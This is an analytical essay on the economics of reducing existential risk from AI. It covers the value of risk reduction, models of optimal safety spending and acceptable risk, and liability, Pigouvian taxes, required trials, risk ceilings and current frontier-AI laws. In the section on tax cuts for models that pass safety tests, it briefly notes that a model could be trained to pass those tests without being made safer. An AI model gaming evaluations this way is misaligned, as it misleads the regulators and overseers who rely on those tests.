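The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly 1,000 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose we halve the risk in this century and leave later risks unchanged. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Survival is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected afterwards, so the benefit is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times v, however high the risk was, so even removing it completely is worth only one century.

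With eight billion people alive throughout, a century contains 800 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by one part in a trillion is therefore worth about ten months of one person's life, while a 10% cut is worth 80 billion years, or about a billion lives of 80 years each. Thorstad argues that reducing the risk may not be astronomically valuable, but he accepts that it could still be valuable.

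He also tries assumptions more favorable to the far future. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 centuries like ours when the risk is 20%, and 495 when it is 2%. If every century has the same value but somebody could cut the risk by 10% in all of them at once, the benefit at 20% risk would be only five-ninths of a century.

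The far future matters most if the danger is high now but will soon become very low. Believers in this idea call the present a "time of perils". The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
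| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 at one point, but his table and formula both give 16.) The result depends on the danger ending soon and almost completely. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the chance of surviving 20 centuries is only about 1%.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. If humanity became more united, for instance, each government might care about everyone instead of only its own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people would then have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, and India and China, with over 15% each, less than seven times as much. He thinks a far larger change would be needed.

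Thorstad takes seriously a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people who are already rich care less about further consumption and more about staying alive. They therefore spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the main worries today are about technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. He also points out that the model assumes societies spend the ideal amount on safety, although each country has a strong incentive to let others pay.

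*High risk, low reward* mentions only in a note the argument that matters most for AI. Some people think a sufficiently advanced and well-controlled AI system could manage all the other dangers and so end the time of perils, although a system that powerful could also be the worst danger of all. Thorstad says this idea raises too many questions for one paper, so his critique is least complete on frontier AI.

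Uncertainty also weakens Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 160 in the second, so the average is about 16. Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. If she lowered its probability from 10% to 1%, the average would fall to 1.7. Thorstad has shown that we can't assume the far future has enormous value, but he hasn't ruled that out.

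A government would have trouble acting on such a value even if it were real. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that many people do not think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A policy that treated it as one could also place extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that the risk of death to billions of living people would justify much more prevention than governments pay for now, even if future generations did not matter at all.

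## How much would it be worth to reduce the risk?

To work out how much governments should spend to protect people alive today, economists need a price for small changes in the risk of death.

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call this $10m the value of a statistical life. It measures how much money people would give up for a little more safety, not a price at which anybody would agree to die.

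Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to do dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8m for 2021, with a range from about $7m to $16.5m.

### Jones's calculation

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) applied this reasoning to AI. At $10m a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head, about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of output per head.

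The simple calculation may give too high a figure, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a risk 100 times as large. It also assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model in which each further dollar is harder to give up and spending has only a limited effect on the risk.

In the model, a person with a given income spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. The risk, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

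u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

V is the wellbeing that the rest of life will bring if humanity survives, and β reduces it because it comes later. If s is the best share of income to spend, then

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180 if a life is valued at $10m. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

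For his main results, Jones assumed that no amount of money could remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. He then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
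| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, as a group the size of today's population | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, this would be true if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. When he gave some weight to future people, the average rose to 18.4%, and only 15% of the runs gave zero.

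### Ten years of spending

The results in the table look too high, even if a life is worth $10m. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. On Jones's assumptions, it would cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth $33,000. Even removing all the risk that money can remove would be worth only $50,000.

The January 2025 draft appears to mix two units of time. It values the rest of a person's life in years of consumption but treats ten years as a single period when it counts the cost of safety. The person therefore gets the benefit of ten years of spending while giving up the equivalent of one. The table below keeps Jones's other assumptions and shows what happens if every year's cost counts in full:

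| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP by Jones's formula | Best share if every year's cost counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

On the corrected figures, a purely selfish population should spend nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, it should still spend more than 8% of GDP. At a risk of 1%, a population that values future people as in the last row of Jones's table should spend about 2.7% of GDP. Jones's simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well. He concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers, but justifying that much now seems to require a higher risk or more effective spending than his main case assumes.

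Spending could quite possibly be more effective than the formula suggests, because the first few billion dollars may do far more good. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100bn a year. At $10m a life, spending that much for ten years, $1tn in total, would have to save 100,000 Americans on average to be worth the cost. That means cutting each American's risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points, while Jones's main case implies a cut of only about 0.01 points. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of AI safety research removes, so a cut of 0.03 points could be easy or impossible.

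### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures instead of a formula. They estimate that the American government could fund a range of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters for less than $400bn over a decade. They then ask whether these measures would pass the cost-benefit test the government already uses for road safety and pollution.

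"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assumes that its proposed measures would cut the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7m puts the benefit at $1.27tn. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646bn, still well above their cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

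Most of these assumptions are cautious. With a life valued at $11.8m, a discount rate of 3% and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit would be about $8tn, or 20 times the cost.

The result depends most on how much the measures would cut the risk, which is a matter of judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. This seems plausible but is hard to check. Under their other cautious assumptions, the measures would break even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, so the conclusion would hold even if the claim were somewhat too optimistic.

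Very little of the cost, at most $10bn, is for AI safety and governance. Most of it is for preventing pandemics, including a network that looks for new germs in waste water. The AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, although nobody can be sure that the research would achieve it. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because past pandemics provide a record to estimate from, and AI has no comparable record. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States $16tn, have come about once a century, so cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth about $32bn a year.

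### What concern for the far future adds

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists would want far more spending than a cost-benefit test supports, but argue that the extra money would add little safety.

They illustrate this with an engineered germ that has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending humanity, so the total risk of extinction is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, so either measure alone removes half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a percentage point. If governments buy the cheapest and most effective protections first, later ones will have less risk left to remove.

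Some measures would help the distant future without doing much for people alive today. A refuge for a small group would save very few people in a catastrophe, but they might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for such measures to the extent that citizens care about them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65bn a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

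Their argument that extra spending achieves little is less convincing for AI. It holds if the most effective measures are also cheap. But slowing AI development might be among the most effective measures, and people could lose a great deal by waiting longer for new medicines and other benefits. The decision to slow down may therefore depend on how much weight we give to future people, even if the decision to fund safety research does not.

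### How much risk is growth worth?

The calculations so far have taken AI's arrival as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring.

The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which is the θ of the earlier sections. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When θ is 2, Jones's formula is

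wellbeing = 7 − 1/c

where c is 1 at today's level of consumption and death counts as zero. Wellbeing is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and can never go above 7. (The 6 comes from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it.)

Infinite wealth would therefore raise wellbeing by only a sixth. If the alternative were to stay at today's level forever, people should accept a chance of death of at most one in seven, or about 14%, to get it. Ordinary growth would make them richer anyway, so in Jones's model the limit is about 7%. These are the highest one-off risks of extinction that he found worth accepting:

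| Risk aversion (θ) | 10% growth, lifespans unchanged | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite wealth, lifespans unchanged | Infinite wealth, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI only makes people richer, those with a θ of 2 or more should accept little risk. Jones considers such values more reasonable than 1, partly because people with a θ of 1 or less should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth. A poor person may reasonably accept more risk than a rich one, because extra consumption benefits her more.

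The answer depends on the size of the risk as well as people's attitude to it (θ). In a simpler version of the model, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. With a θ of 1, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total risk of about 33%. With a θ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start using AI at either value of θ.

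Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life, unlike extra wealth, do not have diminishing returns. Somebody who expects to die of cancer might well accept a serious risk from AI in exchange for a cure. In the columns with doubled lifespans, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from causes other than AI from 1% to 0.5%, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

That is a strong reason to want AI eventually, but a weaker reason to hurry. On Jones's assumptions, waiting a year means an extra 0.5% of people die of ordinary causes, or about 40 million out of eight billion. If a year of safety work cut the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, waiting would save more lives than would be lost. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower.

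He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He points out that many people would not, since extinction would also prevent new generations from following. Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the risk he finds acceptable. If infinite wealth leaves lifespans unchanged, the acceptable risk falls because there is more to lose. It rises above 90% if lifespans double, since many later generations would live longer too.

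### Why another model accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a much stricter conclusion from a similar comparison. They compared ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with AI-driven growth of up to 40% and a chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if θ is 2. (For the 0.28% figure, their text prints 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.)

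Much of the difference between Growiec and Prettner's results and Jones's comes from the value they place on life, not from risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum at which life is worth living. If θ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Using Jones's figure raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner's finding that AI is hardly ever worth any risk therefore depends on valuing life far more than people appear to value their own.

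They argue more persuasively that political leaders and heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks, or may feel that competition forces them to. If such people decide for everyone, society could take a gamble that most of its members would refuse.

### Could faster growth be safer?

Jones compares AI with a safe world without it, as do Growiec and Prettner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, so halting technological progress is also risky.

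Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until it develops better defences. The total risk is nearly 10% if that takes 100 years, but about 5% if faster progress cuts the wait to 50. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, people also pay more for safety as they get richer, so danger may rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger of living with existing technology "state risk" and the danger of developing something new "transition risk". If an experiment has a 1% chance of disaster no matter when somebody runs it, running it sooner does not change the total risk. But if hurrying makes it more dangerous, faster growth raises the transition risk. According to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate of growth may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is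 any state risk.

This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their 2024 version on progress that speeds up equally in every sector, including the ones that make people safer. A race to build more capable AI could bring the danger forward more than the defences.

In a 2024 abstract, Aschenbrenner and Trammell also accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could cancel the benefit of faster growth. Growiec and Prettner explain that humanity avoids eventual extinction in this model only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough. People could still live well if output were enormous, but nearly all of it would be spent on safety.

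### When the expected loss has no limit

The calculations above give finite answers because each assumes a particular risk and a finite loss. Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that deep uncertainty can make the expected loss infinite. He called this the dismal theorem and developed it with climate change in mind.

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose wellbeing falls as 1/c rises, as in Jones's formula with a θ of 2, and each disaster is half as likely as the one before:

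| Consumption falls to | Chance | Loss of wellbeing | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 1 in 200 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 1/8 | 1 in 400 | 7 | 0.018 |
| 1/16 | 1 in 800 | 15 | 0.019 |

Each further row adds nearly 0.02, so the total grows without limit, even though the chance that any of these disasters happens is only 2%. People should then be willing to give up almost everything they own to remove the risk. Weitzman argued that such tails arise naturally when we have little data, because we cannot rule out that the true range of outcomes is much wider than we think.

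The main objection, which Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck both raised in different forms, is that the infinity comes from assuming that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. But people cross roads and take dangerous jobs for a bit more pay, so they treat even death as a finite loss.

In Jones's formula, death is a loss of 6 units of wellbeing. If nothing can be worse than death, the expected loss in the example is only about 0.055 units, and people should give up about 5% of their consumption to remove the risk. If the worst possible fate were 100 times as bad as death, they should give up about 15%. Weitzman accepted that a limit on how bad outcomes can be makes the answer finite, but argued that the answer then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. In this example, a limit 100 times as high only about triples the answer.

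The theorem therefore shows that leaving out the worst outcomes because they are unlikely can be a serious mistake, but not that society should pay any price to avoid an AI disaster. In the example, disasters worse than a fall to a quarter of today's consumption have a total chance of 0.5%, but they account for more than half of the expected loss even when death is the worst possible outcome.

### More than one catastrophe

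AI is one of several dangers that a society could spend money to reduce. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that a society can go wrong by evaluating each danger separately, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing any one of them alone would be.

Suppose people would permanently give up 50% of their consumption to remove catastrophe A, and 20% to remove catastrophe B, in each case with the other danger still present. If w is what they would pay to remove both, Martin and Pindyck's model gives

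(1 − w)^(1−θ) − 1 = [(1 − 0.5)^(1−θ) − 1] + [(1 − 0.2)^(1−θ) − 1]

If θ is 2, w is about 56%, not 70%. Once A is gone, people expect to be richer, so a given percentage loss from B would hurt them less, and they would give up only 11% of their consumption to remove it. If removing A costs 20% of consumption and removing B costs 15%, removing either would be worthwhile on its own, but society should remove only A.

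This example is about disasters that make survivors poorer. With extinction risks, removing one can instead make removing another more valuable. If AI and an engineered pandemic each had a 50% chance of ending humanity, removing one risk would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other would then raise it from 50% to 100%. If each risk were 1%, removing the second would add hardly more than removing the first. A government therefore has to compare whole protection programmes, and the best one may leave out some projects that look worthwhile alone.

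### What developers spend now

Spending on safety is clearly far below the amounts Jones considers, but it is hard to say by how much. The best recent figure from a developer is a share of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

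Anthropic's draft prospectus did not put a dollar value on reducing the risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" in the prospectus and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing and talent.

At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $18bn a year on computing and infrastructure. If 6% of that went to safety, a rough estimate of safety spending would be $1.1bn a year. The true amount spent on computing for safety is probably lower, because much of the $18bn pays for serving customers rather than for research. But the estimate leaves out safety researchers' salaries, which may be substantial.

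Jones's $100bn a year is about 90 times one company's $1.1bn, but it is for a whole country. We also can't compare the 6% directly with his 15.8%, because the 6% is a share of a company's research computing and the 15.8% is a share of GDP. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called the 6% a conservative estimate and said that computing was an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people. The week in July that the figure covers may also have been unusual.

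Safety work is also hard to define. Teaching a model to follow instructions may prevent an accident, but it also makes a product that customers will pay for, so a developer would do much of this work anyway. Other safety measures use no computing. When OpenAI paused some of its training for 11 days, it mainly lost time, which would not appear in a safety budget. Similarly, in Jones's Covid comparison, the 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on avoiding the virus was mostly activity that did not take place, such as restaurant meals and holidays.

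## What kind of regulation does the argument support?

A government that thinks developers do too little safety work can make them pay for harm after it happens, tax them for the risk beforehand, or use ex ante regulation (rules that apply before harm occurs, such as tests, audits or licences). The mismatch between who profits from frontier AI and who is harmed by it is a reason to intervene, but it doesn't determine which of these to choose.

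### Courts or rules?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. They do not all point the same way for frontier AI:

| Consideration | Frontier AI | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Mostly the developer | Liability |
| Can the injurer pay for the harm? | Not for a $5tn disaster | Regulation |
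| Will the victims sue? | Perhaps not, and after extinction nobody could | Regulation |
| What does the system cost to run? | Courts act only after harm, but there are few developers to inspect | Liability, slightly |

The best argument for liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows more than the regulator about the harm it could do. In Shavell's (1983) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, firms differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator knows only the average, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Suppose one AI company could do $1bn of harm and another $9bn. A standard suited to $5bn would require too many precautions from the first company and too few from the second.

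Developers do not know everything, though. METR and Redwood, both outsiders, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. A regulator could also collect accident reports from every company, and intelligence agencies could tell it which terrorist groups are looking for help with weapons. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not, so its rules can correct firms that underestimate the danger.

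The points about payment and lawsuits both weaken liability, and together they do more damage than either would alone. The formula given earlier for the costs of a judgment-proof firm, with assets A and possible harm H, gains a factor q for the chance that anybody sues:

x + p(x) · q · min(H, A)

A developer worth $1tn that has an even chance of being sued over a $5tn disaster acts as if the harm were only $500bn. Halving a 1% chance of that disaster is worth $25bn to society but $2.5bn to the developer. Punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but neither would close it for the largest disasters.

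Regulation can cost more to run than negligence law because inspectors have to check firms that have done nothing wrong, whereas courts look only at firms that somebody has sued. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) treats this as a basic advantage of negligence law. The advantage matters much less for a handful of frontier developers than for a country's millions of drivers.

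Shavell's main conclusion is that combining regulation with liability is usually best. A minimum standard stops firms from doing far too little, and liability gives the more dangerous ones a reason to do more than the standard requires. Because liability also leads firms to take precautions, the standard can be lower than if it were used alone, so the regulator's mistakes do less harm. But if the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no firm would go beyond the standard, liability adds nothing.

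Whether liability or rules work better for frontier developers depends on the size of the harm. A developer worth $1tn can pay for the damage if its chatbot ruins a customer or contributes to a cyberattack that costs $1bn, so liability gives it a good reason to prevent such harms. It couldn't pay for a disaster costing trillions, so preventing one depends mostly on rules.

### What would the right tax be?

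Another way to act before a disaster is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a developer for the expected harm it would otherwise not pay for. In the first section's example, the release is worth $20bn to the developer, which bears only $10bn of the $50bn of expected harm. The right tax is therefore the other $40bn. It turns the developer's expected gain of $10bn into an expected loss of $30bn, so the developer cancels the release.

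But users in that example also gained $40bn that the developer could not collect, so the release would leave society $10bn better off, and the tax on its own would stop it. To correct both errors, the government would have to charge the developer $40bn for the risk and pay it $40bn for the benefit to users.

Even if the $40bn is handed straight back, the tax gives the developer a reason to make the model safer, because the tax depends on how dangerous the model is and the payment does not. Suppose the developer can spend $15bn on tests that halve the chance of disaster. Its tax then falls from $40bn to $20bn, and its expected damages fall from $10bn to $5bn. The tests save it $25bn, so it runs them. Without the tax, they would save it only $5bn, and it would skip them. A flat fee on every release would not have this effect.

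The government therefore has to know how dangerous each model is, and this is where the idea runs into trouble. The tax in the example is the chance of disaster multiplied by $4tn, the part of the harm that the developer could not pay:

| Chance of disaster | Tax |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4bn |
| 1% | $40bn |
| 10% | $400bn |

Faivre and Cen call the probability and cost of a catastrophe "inherently speculative", and they warn that corrective taxes work badly when the state cannot take account of everything that affects the harm. An official who assumed a probability of 0.1% when the true figure was 1% would undercharge by $36bn, and nobody could prove the mistake for years.

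Governments could tax something easier to measure, such as computing power, electricity or the amount of text a model produces. A tax on computing power would discourage large models, but it would tax computing used for safety research at the same rate as computing used to make models more capable. Developers might also move their training abroad or design models to stay just under any legal threshold.

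For large models with many possible uses, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits instead. That would raise money, but it would not make the developer in the example more careful. A 30% tax on the $20bn would leave it with $14bn against an expected loss of $10bn, so it would still go ahead. Tests costing $15bn would still save it only $5bn, so it would still have no financial reason to run them.

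The money raised by a levy might do more good than the incentive it creates. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10m in the 2026 financial year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have raised $33m. Tax laws can also pass the US Senate with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

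Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for models that do well on safety tests. This comes closer to charging for the risk, but a developer could train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. The government would also need trustworthy tests, and if it had them, it could simply require models to pass them instead of offering a tax cut.

### Trying a model on a few people first

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, compares taxes and liability with required testing. Its model has one developer, two periods and a product whose harm to outsiders is uncertain. In the first period, the developer can release the product to everyone or test it on some people. The more people use it, the better the chance of learning how harmful it is before the second period.

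Society should release the product to everybody at once only if

u − i ≥ (N + χ) · e

where u is what the product is worth to a user and i is the harm the user expects to suffer from it. Each user also does expected harm e to each of N households. The developer may suffer like one more household, in which case χ is 1, or not at all, in which case χ is 0. The developer releases the product to everybody when

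u − i ≥ χ · e_d

where e_d is its own estimate of the harm. So it leaves out the N households completely, and it is also more optimistic than the regulator. Left alone, it releases the product widely in cases where society would want a limited trial, and when it does run a trial, it includes too many people.

A town of 10,000 people shows how the different policies work. Suppose that a product is worth $100 a year to each user and is either harmless or does $400 of harm to other people for each user. The regulator thinks the odds are even, while the developer thinks there is only a 20% chance of harm. The developer can pay any damages, and does not suffer from the harm itself. If a sixteenth of the town tries the product, there is a one-in-four chance of learning the truth, and if everybody does, the truth is certain to come out. With Guerreiro and colleagues' formulas, the results over two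 years are:

| Policy | First-year users | Expected result for the town, by the regulator's odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | −$2m |
| Liability for harm done | 10,000 | −$500,000 |
| A tax in advance, equal to expected harm | 1,600 | +$40,000 |
| A required trial, then approval or withdrawal | 625 | +$62,500 |

Under liability, the developer expects to pay only $80 in damages for each user, so it sells to the whole town. If the product proves harmful, the developer will withdraw it in the second year, but users will already have been harmed in the first. A tax based on the regulator's odds prevents this, but the developer still runs too large a trial because it is too confident that the trial will end in permission to sell.

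If the regulator knew what the developer believed, it could adjust the tax until exactly 625 people took part. But the adjusted tax is lower for a developer that seems more worried, so every developer would claim to be worried. The required trial avoids this problem because the regulator sets the trial's size and then looks at the results, without needing to know what the developer thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this produces the best possible outcome without a tax or liability, and still works when a developer cannot pay for all the harm.

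"Best" here means best by the regulator's odds, the assumption a critic should question first. If the developer's 20% is right, selling to everybody at once would be worth $1m to the town over two years, while the required trial would produce only $212,500. The model shows how a regulator can get its way with an overconfident developer, but it can't establish that the developer's odds are wrong.

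A trial also helps only if the danger shows up on a small scale and the developer can still withdraw the product. Neither is certain for frontier AI. An AI model that helps one person in ten million to make a weapon would probably look harmless in a trial with 10,000 users. Nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded, and for releases that cannot be reversed, the best policy in the theoretical model is either to allow them or to forbid them. Trials can also do harm themselves, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

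Companies sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. A developer that would be blamed for an accident has some reason to run a trial, but a law would also cover rivals that might skip it to get ahead.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

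Another approach is to limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping each frontier developer's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors, at a level such as 1% a month. A 1% cap is looser than it sounds, because a company at the limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and three such companies would run about 30% between them.

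Governments that slow down their own developers also worry about losing the lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep the risk below a ceiling and to keep development from falling more than a year behind. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

In Gan's main example, a developer going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. With a year's delay, it has 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the company's computing power goes into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The shortest possible time is therefore

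17.2 / a months

where a is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's main assumption. If a is 1, there is enough time, but if a is below about 0.57, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

| Productivity of safety research (a) | Shortest time needed | Can the government keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.7 | 25 months | Yes, but only just |
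| 0.6 | 29 months | Gan's results do not settle it |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |

The plan that succeeds when a is about 0.7 starts with a year in which the developer does only safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At that value of a, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that a was at least 1, seven and a half months of preparation would be enough, and the loss would fall to about 4%. Finding out how well safety research works could therefore spare customers much of the loss.

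A government could instead regulate how developers use their computing power, for example by requiring them to reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety. This makes the delay predictable but not the risk. If safety research turned out to be useless, the slower schedule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. A risk ceiling limits the risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. In Gan's example, the ceiling would delay development by 25 months if a were 0.5 and by 52 months if a were 0.25.

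The 75% figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement and is far above most researchers' estimates. Gan shows that the productivity needed stays the same if the danger and the ceiling are scaled down together, so the conclusion does not depend on being that pessimistic. Enforcement is a harder problem, because inspectors can count chips, but a monthly ceiling requires measuring the chance of an event that has never happened. Until assessors can do that, a ceiling is more useful for thinking about the other rules than as a law.

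### What the laws require

The laws that apply to frontier developers are more modest than any of these proposals. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish information, while the European Union's AI Act also requires them to test their models and reduce the risks:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
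| Harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, from one incident | The same | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely, with no figure given |
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with the strictest duties for those whose revenue is over $500m a year | Developers above the same two thresholds | Developers of models sold in the EU, normally those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train |
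| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
| Largest penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
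| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

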